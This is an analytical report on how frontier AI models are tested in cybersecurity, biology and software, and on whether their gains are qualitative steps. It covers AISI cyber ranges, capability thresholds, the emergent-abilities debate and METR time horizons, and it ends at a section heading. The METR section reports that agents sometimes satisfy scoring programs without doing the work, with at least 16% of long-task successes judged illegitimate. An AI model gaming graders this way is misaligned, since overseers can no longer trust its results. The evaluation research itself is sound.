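# Frontier AI gains in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and whether they are qualitative steps

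## What was tested, and what a qualitative step would be

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Developers, government institutes and independent groups test them on work where great skill could do much good or harm, and computer security, biology and software development have drawn most of the attention. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated network, evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. A day later the biosecurity group SecureBio reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results showed mixed changes and no distinct step.

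Both findings can be true. GPT-6.2 Astra may really have gained more in one field than in the other. But the two groups also used very different tests, and people mean different things by a "step".

### Models, agents and the software around them

The frontier models are large language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text and code, then train them further to follow instructions and reason through problems. The same model can answer a question about virology, write a web page and hunt for a bug, so a single release can change scores in all three fields. During training, the developer saves versions called checkpoints, and one product name can cover several of them. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI got better results from a newer version of Claude Mythos a month after the model's launch.

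An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. It opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, perhaps hundreds of times. A language model can only produce text, so it needs software, called a scaffold, to carry out the commands, return the results and keep notes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared the strongest models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers on SWE-bench, a public set of software problems. In late 2024, the outside developers' scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the test had become too easy.

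Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt at a task. Testers also set other limits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one security test that allows 300 turns and another that stops after two hours. An agent that would succeed in 400 turns fails the 300-turn test, as does one that would never succeed. A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, its budget and its number of attempts. AISI ran each task in its trends report ten times per model by default, and acknowledges that its figures may generally understate what the models can do.

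Developers filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, limit who gets access and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Testers have to remove these safeguards to measure what a model is able to do. AISI did so for Zero Energy, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards switched on or off. SecureBio also excluded from its knowledge scores every question that the model refused. Figures of this kind describe the model's ability, and a member of the public could often get much less from the released product.

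### The models and their dates

Seven models come up again and again in the evidence from 2026.

| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Restricted preview |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | By mid-May | Available to AISI for comparison by then |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Restricted, alongside the public Claude Fable 5 |
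| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Before September | Limited access at first |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Early September | System card of 3 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | General |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | General |

Anthropic at first judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced it to cloud customers on those terms. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of that class (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. With Fable 5, Anthropic passes sensitive security questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,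 according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), so a test of Fable may measure the safeguards as much as the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the November version as the company's most capable model for technical work.

OpenAI's release date for a model can fall weeks or months after its first use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions a limited-access release of that model, and SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra by 26 October, three weeks before the public did. The firmest dates for the two Astra models are those on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a developer publishes its safety tests of a model.

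### Three kinds of work

Writing software means turning a description of what a program should do into code that does it. Maintaining software takes up much of a programmer's working time and is harder to test. The programmer has to change a large program that other people wrote without breaking the parts that worked, and leave it clear enough for the next person to understand. A computer can check whether the changed program still passes its tests, but the project's maintainers have to judge whether they would want to keep the change.

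Security work starts from vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a proof of concept, which shows that an attacker can reach or trigger the bug, from an exploit, which is working code that makes real use of it. Many bugs are never turned into exploits. An attacker targeting an organisation may need several exploits in a row, as well as stolen passwords and a fair amount of searching, to get from one computer to the data that matters.

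Some cybersecurity tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles. The model proves it has solved one by producing a hidden piece of text. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model can attempt a whole attack from beginning to end. AISI sorts its shorter tasks by the experience a human would need, from less than a year (apprentice) to ten years or more (expert).

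Programming skill carries over to much of this. Finding a security flaw, like finding an ordinary bug, requires reading code closely and noticing where it behaves differently from what the programmer intended. An exploit is itself a small program, and getting it to work takes the same cycle of running it, reading the error and trying again. Software can often check the result, and in one of the tests that Cheng and colleagues used, it scores every exploit without a human or AI judge. Anthropic has said that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for these abilities, and that they followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI took a similar view after testing GPT-5.5, according to gentic.news. The same gains help with repairing flaws. But ordinary programming gives little practice in staying unnoticed on a monitored network.

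Biological work involves more steps, including physical laboratory work. A researcher has to know the field, plan an experiment, write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), carry it out, work out why it failed and interpret the data. A language model can help with everything except handling the samples, and testers have built separate tests for most of these steps. SecureBio sets difficult questions from research and laboratory practice and compares the model's answers with those of experts with doctorates. It also has agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers, and its own virologists question the model by hand. AISI marks protocols out of ten, and a mark below five means that an essential component is missing. It has also tried selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the marks are valid.

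Interpreting laboratory data is a separate skill, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of it in November 2026. The test gives agents the raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Its premise is that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, while many older tests use figures that scientists selected for publication.

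This difference between the fields matters for interpreting the contrast of December 2026. An agent that breaks into a simulated network has carried out the attack, at least in the simulation, whereas somebody still has to make even a flawless protocol work at a bench. Feedback is also slower in biology, where a cell culture may take days, while a program fails within seconds and the agent can try again at once. So even if a model had improved by the same amount in both fields, and it is unclear what that would mean, the improvement could show up as a finished attack in cybersecurity and as a few more correct answers in biology.

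### Four meanings of a qualitative step

Descriptions of AI gains as steps have quickly become common. In an April post, whose opening is reproduced in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called Mythos Preview a "step up" in a field that was already improving fast. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic wrote of a "step-change" in the ability to develop exploits. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further with the headline *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Such phrases can refer to a break in a trend, the first completion of a task, the crossing of a capability threshold, or a change in what happens in the world, and evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

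A trend break is a result clearly above what earlier progress predicted. To claim one, an analyst needs a series of comparable scores, a trend line fitted to them and some idea of how far individual models normally deviate from it. The choice of line can change the result considerably. Anthropic estimated that its models' overall progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 by the time of Mythos Preview, depending on the date chosen for the bend in the line. A shortage of sufficiently hard tests added to the uncertainty. On saturated tests, which the best models nearly always pass, large and small gains look alike because scores are already near the top.

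First completions, in which a model finishes a kind of task that every earlier model failed, are easier to establish because they require no line-fitting. In April, for example, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. How much a first completion means depends on the task. AISI cautioned that its simulations at the time had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. First completions also depend on which tests exist. If AISI had not built a simulation of that difficulty, the model would have had the same ability, but nobody would have recorded when it appeared.

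Most people ultimately care about changes in the world, such as whether break-ins become more or less common, whether repairs get faster, and whether people can carry out experiments they could not have managed before. These changes depend on price, access, motive and defences as much as on what the best model can do. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. According to the agency, the attackers used no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker would have lacked. The attacks had changed in speed, scale, persistence and cost, helped by ready-made hacking software and cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. On this account, the increase did not require any model to do something for the first time.

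### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. This lets the developer decide what would be too dangerous for an ordinary release before it has a finished model and a launch date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows one way to do this.

OpenAI tracks a field closely only if AI ability in it has a plausible route to severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The ability must also be measurable. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and people must not already be able to cause it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021. Under the April 2025 version of these criteria, the company tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and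 AI self-improvement.

For each field, OpenAI then writes a threat model, which describes who might do what with the AI's help, and derives two thresholds from it. A model reaches High when it significantly increases existing dangers. It reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, so Critical is defined as a qualitative step. In biology, High means giving a novice with basic technical training real help towards creating a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

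The definitions concern what people could do with a model, or what a model could do to real systems. No single test measures this directly, and a test score is at best an indicator. OpenAI groups the tests in its GPT-6.2 system card by the threshold they inform. For biology, the card lists tests for both High and Critical. For cybersecurity, it lists them only for Critical, presumably because the company considers the question of High settled. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

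Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore a judgement, and precaution can influence it. OpenAI said before the release of GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and at release it concluded that the model met it. The size of the latest improvement does not determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A small gain can be enough for a model just below it, while a model far below it can improve much more without being reclassified.

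### An invented case

Suppose an institute builds a simulated attack of 30 steps, each depending on the one before, and gives every new model ten attempts. Four models, released four months apart, reach steps 14, 18, 22 and 26 in their best attempts. Four months later, a fifth model completes all 30 steps.

That is a first completion, because no AI had done it before, but it is not a trend break, because anyone could have predicted 30 by extending the existing line. Suppose also that the developer's threshold concerns attacks on well-defended targets, and that nobody was defending the simulated network. The result then gives the developer a good reason to run a harder test, but it does not show that the model has crossed the threshold. And if the developer lets only forty software companies use the model, all of them to repair their own code, the number of successful attacks may not change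 in the following month.

If the simulation had been 60 steps long and the fifth model had reached step 45, the institute would have had a clear break in the trend but no completion to announce.

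## How steady improvement can produce a sudden result

In the invented case, the scores rose evenly because the institute counted how many steps each model completed. If it had recorded only whether each model finished, the five models would have scored zero, zero, zero, zero and one, and the same steady improvement would have looked like a breakthrough. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many of the sudden gains in language models come from this kind of scoring.

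### The emergent-abilities debate

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It plots published test scores for several families of models against the computation used to train them. On dozens of tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing while computation grew by orders of magnitude, then rose well above that level. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored far above chance.

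Such flat stretches were easy to misread. On a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with a similar design and far more training.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also saw that the scoring might be hiding gradual improvement. For six of the tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer was already rising in small models whose scores had not improved. But they did not think scoring was the whole explanation, because similar jumps occurred on many classification tasks, where answers have no parts that could earn partial credit.

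A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring was the main explanation for sudden jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets a whole five-digit answer right with probability p^5, which is 3% when p is 0.5 and 59% when p is 0.9. As p rises steadily, a score that gives credit only for perfect answers therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong digits falls in proportion to the error rate, without a jump.

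Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of edits needed to correct each answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. They also generated many more test questions and found that the small models got some right, but too few to show up in a short test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities had appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

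The 92% figure describes which scores the claims relied on. The researchers could rescore only the models whose outputs they could get, so they could not establish that all of those jumps would vanish under a gentler score. They acknowledged that language models might still have emergent abilities.

Newer experiments suggest that some do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in chance factors such as their starting values. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in the training data and one that could not. The share of successful copies grew gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size, as is usual, could easily have seen a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score,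 so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found abrupt gains within individual training runs. They tracked the probability that open models of 14 to 410 million parameters gave to the correct next token, another continuous measure. It stayed very low for part of the training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next as the model learned which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying that learned pattern into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the gain. Larger models made this jump sooner on average, though the timing varied by chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, attributes some, but not all, reported jumps to the choice of score.

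These experiments used small models and narrow tasks. A frontier model needs many skills to finish a long task. If it acquires them at different times, its overall ability may grow smoothly even though each skill arrives abruptly. However, nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier model, so chance could explain part of the difference between one release and the next.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

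A long task resembles a long answer that earns credit only if every part is correct. If an agent gets each of n necessary steps right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake, it completes the task with probability p^n. The table applies this formula to 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones. Its values are calculated, not measured on real models.

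| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of at least one completion in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% | Over 99% |

As the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of steps completed per attempt grows from 4 to 15, with no obvious jump. Over the same range, the chance that at least one of ten attempts completes the whole task rises from 1% to 88%. A tester would therefore probably see the first completion while a typical attempt still failed before the halfway point.

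Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When s is one half, an agent that gets 98% of steps right can complete a task of about 34 steps. At 99% the length is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Going from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of task that the agent can complete half the time, even though it looks like a small gain near the maximum score on a test of single steps.

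### Failure at a constant rate

Real work rarely divides into countable steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) measures a task's length by the minutes a human would need to do it. The data came from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success on tasks with the time people take to do them. METR summarises each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability such as 50%.

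Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of work, however far it has got. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For a task of length t and a half-life T:

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time completes two-day tasks a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, is therefore about 0.32 of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

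The formula also limits how sudden a jump steady progress can explain. The success rate depends only on the ratio of t to T, so raising it from 5% to 75% requires a half-life about ten times as long, whether the task takes an hour or a month. If half-lives double every seven months, as in the data that Ord used, this takes about two years. If a tester instead allows ten independent attempts and requires only one success, raising the chance of passing from 5% to 75% requires a half-life 2.6 times as long. That takes less than ten months.

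So the number of attempts matters a lot when explaining a jump by compounding. If one model succeeds in 5% of single attempts and its successor succeeds in 75% three months later, compounding at the old pace does not explain the jump. Either the failure rate fell much faster than before, or the formula does not fit.

### Where the simple formulas break down

Both formulas assume that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n only as a baseline because agents can still succeed after an error, and correlations between errors can make the true success rate much higher or lower than p^n.

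With enough error correction, the decay almost disappears. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in a version that takes over a million moves. An agent with a 1% error rate would typically go wrong within the first hundred or so. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent and kept drawing answers until one of them was k votes ahead. If there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right one wins with probability

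1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model is right 99% of the time at each step and an answer needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, the chance of completing a million moves without an error is roughly one in three. Requiring a four-vote lead raises it to about 99% with the same model. The actual system made no errors, and fairly small models were good enough. But the method requires a task already divided into tiny steps, and the right answer must be the most likely one at each step. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network does not have its task divided this way in advance.

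Agents working without help recover much less often. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that, in software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. In 69.5% of the runs in which an agent made a mistake, it never recovered to solve the task. One error may well lead to the next, but hard tasks also produce more errors of every kind, and these figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

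Sinha and colleagues could separate them because they planted the errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, stayed correct through 15 turns in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible.

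Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single response. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 with at least 80% accuracy. A change in how a model works can therefore remove one cause of failure on long tasks, as well as make each step a little more reliable. Sinha and colleagues cautioned that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where agents can fail in many more ways.

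Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes the constant failure rate hard to test. Ord had noticed from the start that humans did not fit the formula. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so at a constant rate they would have completed only 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate appeared to fall for every model, and fell faster for humans. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the constant rate. On the new curve, agents do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

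The data may not support that conclusion either. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks are hard and an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on them, while the other half are easy and its half-life is ten hours. Its average success rate would be 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve flattens as if the agent became more reliable as it worked, although its failure rate is constant within every task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of this general kind can fit a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

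Zhao also tested whether the opening of a long task is as easy as the same work on its own. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, carried out chains of simple calculations. It got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The success rate per step can therefore depend on the length of the task, which p^n does not allow for.

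The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon, where data are plentiful and the rival curves nearly agree, but the curves diverge widely at high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Ord found that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. The length of task a model completes half the time is therefore not a safe basis for estimating how long it can work with almost no failures.

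### A predictable jump can still matter

If a smooth measure underlies a jump, the jump is predictable in principle, but actually predicting it is harder. Wei and colleagues had smooth measures for six tasks and still could not tell from them at what model size the scores would rise.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that score close to zero. They gave the models varying amounts of help, for example by showing them part of a worked solution, and fitted one curve to the effects of help and training computation together. Then they read off the curve's prediction for a much larger model with no help at all. In one case, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the larger model's computation, they predicted its score on school mathematics problems to within three percentage points. The true score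 was 25.9%, and a standard extrapolation from the same small models came out 13 points too low.

The larger model already existed, so the researchers were predicting withheld results, not the abilities of a future model. They suggest that safety teams could use the method to anticipate dangerous abilities. But they tested it only on questions with short answers, and it has not yet been shown to work for long tasks done by agents.

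Predictability also varies by subject, so regular progress in one field is little reason to expect it in another. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used earlier models to estimate the scores achievable with a given amount of training computation, then checked the estimates against later releases. The estimates held up well on four of six tests, but in mathematical reasoning, newer models kept scoring higher with the same amount of computation.

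Even if we could forecast the jump perfectly, we would still have to judge how much it matters. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best score arguably depends on what people prefer. For some purposes, people have good reason to prefer an all-or-nothing score. If an attacker has to complete 32 steps to reach a company's data, the company may lose nothing until the last step and then lose everything, even if average progress has been rising smoothly for a year.

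In other cases partial success is worth a lot. An attacker who gets stuck at step 20 may already have stolen passwords, and a skilled accomplice might be able to do the rest. An unfinished program can save a programmer a day's work. An all-or-nothing score then makes earlier models look less dangerous or less useful than they were, and exaggerates the improvement when a later model completes the task.

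The main benefit of predicting a jump is time to prepare. In the 32-step example, a developer that tracked only completions would probably have seen none in ten attempts at a success rate of 80% per step. At 90% per step, there would still have been about a 70% chance of seeing none in ten attempts. If the developer had also tracked the average number of steps completed, it would have seen this more than double between those two success rates, from 4 to 9.

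## Timed tasks in software and cybersecurity

The data behind Ord's half-life formula came from METR, whose time horizons for software are the best-known measure of the length of tasks models can complete. AISI has made a version for cybersecurity. Both measures put several generations of models on one scale, so analysts can look for a break in the trend. But by spring 2026 the best models failed few tasks in either set, and the estimates were least certain for these models, which people most wanted to compare.

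### How METR makes a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a new set of very short software tasks for measuring pre-2023 models. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

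METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

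An agent then attempts each task six times, within limits on tokens and time. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Its reviewers check suspicious runs, because agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly the odds worsen as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β), and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

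For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026 were a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of an hour and a half. These horizons are three doublings apart, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 37%. The curve then gives a model with these horizons a 72% chance of success on a three-hour task, 61% on a six-hour task and 39% on a 24-hour task. Success falls off much more gently than under Ord's original constant failure rate, which would put the 80% horizon at nearly four hours.

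A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

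The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer or someone in their first week at a company. An employee who already knew the program would often be faster, so a two-hour horizon may correspond to rather less than two hours of that employee's work.

### METR's estimates and the shortage of long tasks

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
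| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older ones less. It noted that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as the task suite saturated.

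The original work found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but an exponential curve fitted much better. Growth has been faster since 2023, but how much faster depends on the tasks. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old suite of 170 tasks and 131 days with the new suite. For models released since 2024, the estimates were 109 days with the old suite and 89 days with the new one.

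Most of the change in the doubling time came from the tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend steeper. METR considered the new suite an improvement, and the new doubling time was within the old one's confidence interval. Still, revising the test changed the apparent pace of progress by a fifth, which is substantial.

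METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only five of them. Even with the added tasks, it warned in January that relatively few remained that the latest models could not do. Opus 4.6 came out a week later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed on 14 January that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In early February, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour figure literally because it relied on few long tasks and many guessed completion times.

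The fit estimates the 50% point from the task lengths at which successes give way to failures. If a model hardly ever fails, the interval is wide because a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours fits the results about as well as one that crosses at 60 hours. The lower end of the interval is still informative, because a model with a two-hour horizon would have failed many more of the tasks. The upper end mostly reflects the lack of longer tasks in the test.

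On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Metavert, METR also reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. A time horizon measured on long tasks therefore depends on how well reviewers catch cheating as well as on the agent's skill.

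METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with results from a revised set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, states that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

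If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 7.5 times that of Opus 4.5, which was released a little over nine months earlier. That implies a doubling time of about 3.2 months. But given the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone, it could be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.4 months, before counting any uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra. The two points are therefore compatible with both the 131-day (4.3-month) doubling time that METR found in January and a considerable acceleration.

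The models looked weaker on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easier to train on work that a computer can check, and METR's older tasks are all of that kind, so the horizon may rise faster than ability at work that needs judgement.

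### Errors in the human times

The measure rests on four human attempts per task, and often on none, but the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that most people fail is harder than it appears from the times of the few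 who succeed.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert. The time horizons measured for recent models would then be too short, and growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, in METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for a given model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line log₂(t) with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all 26 models in the data. This predicted success on withheld data better than METR's approach. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than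 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but their result weakens one sign of acceleration. METR estimated a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Much of that tenfold rise occurred on the flat part of the curve, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in minutes. This may partly explain why trend lines that start in 2024 are the steepest.

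### AISI's security tasks

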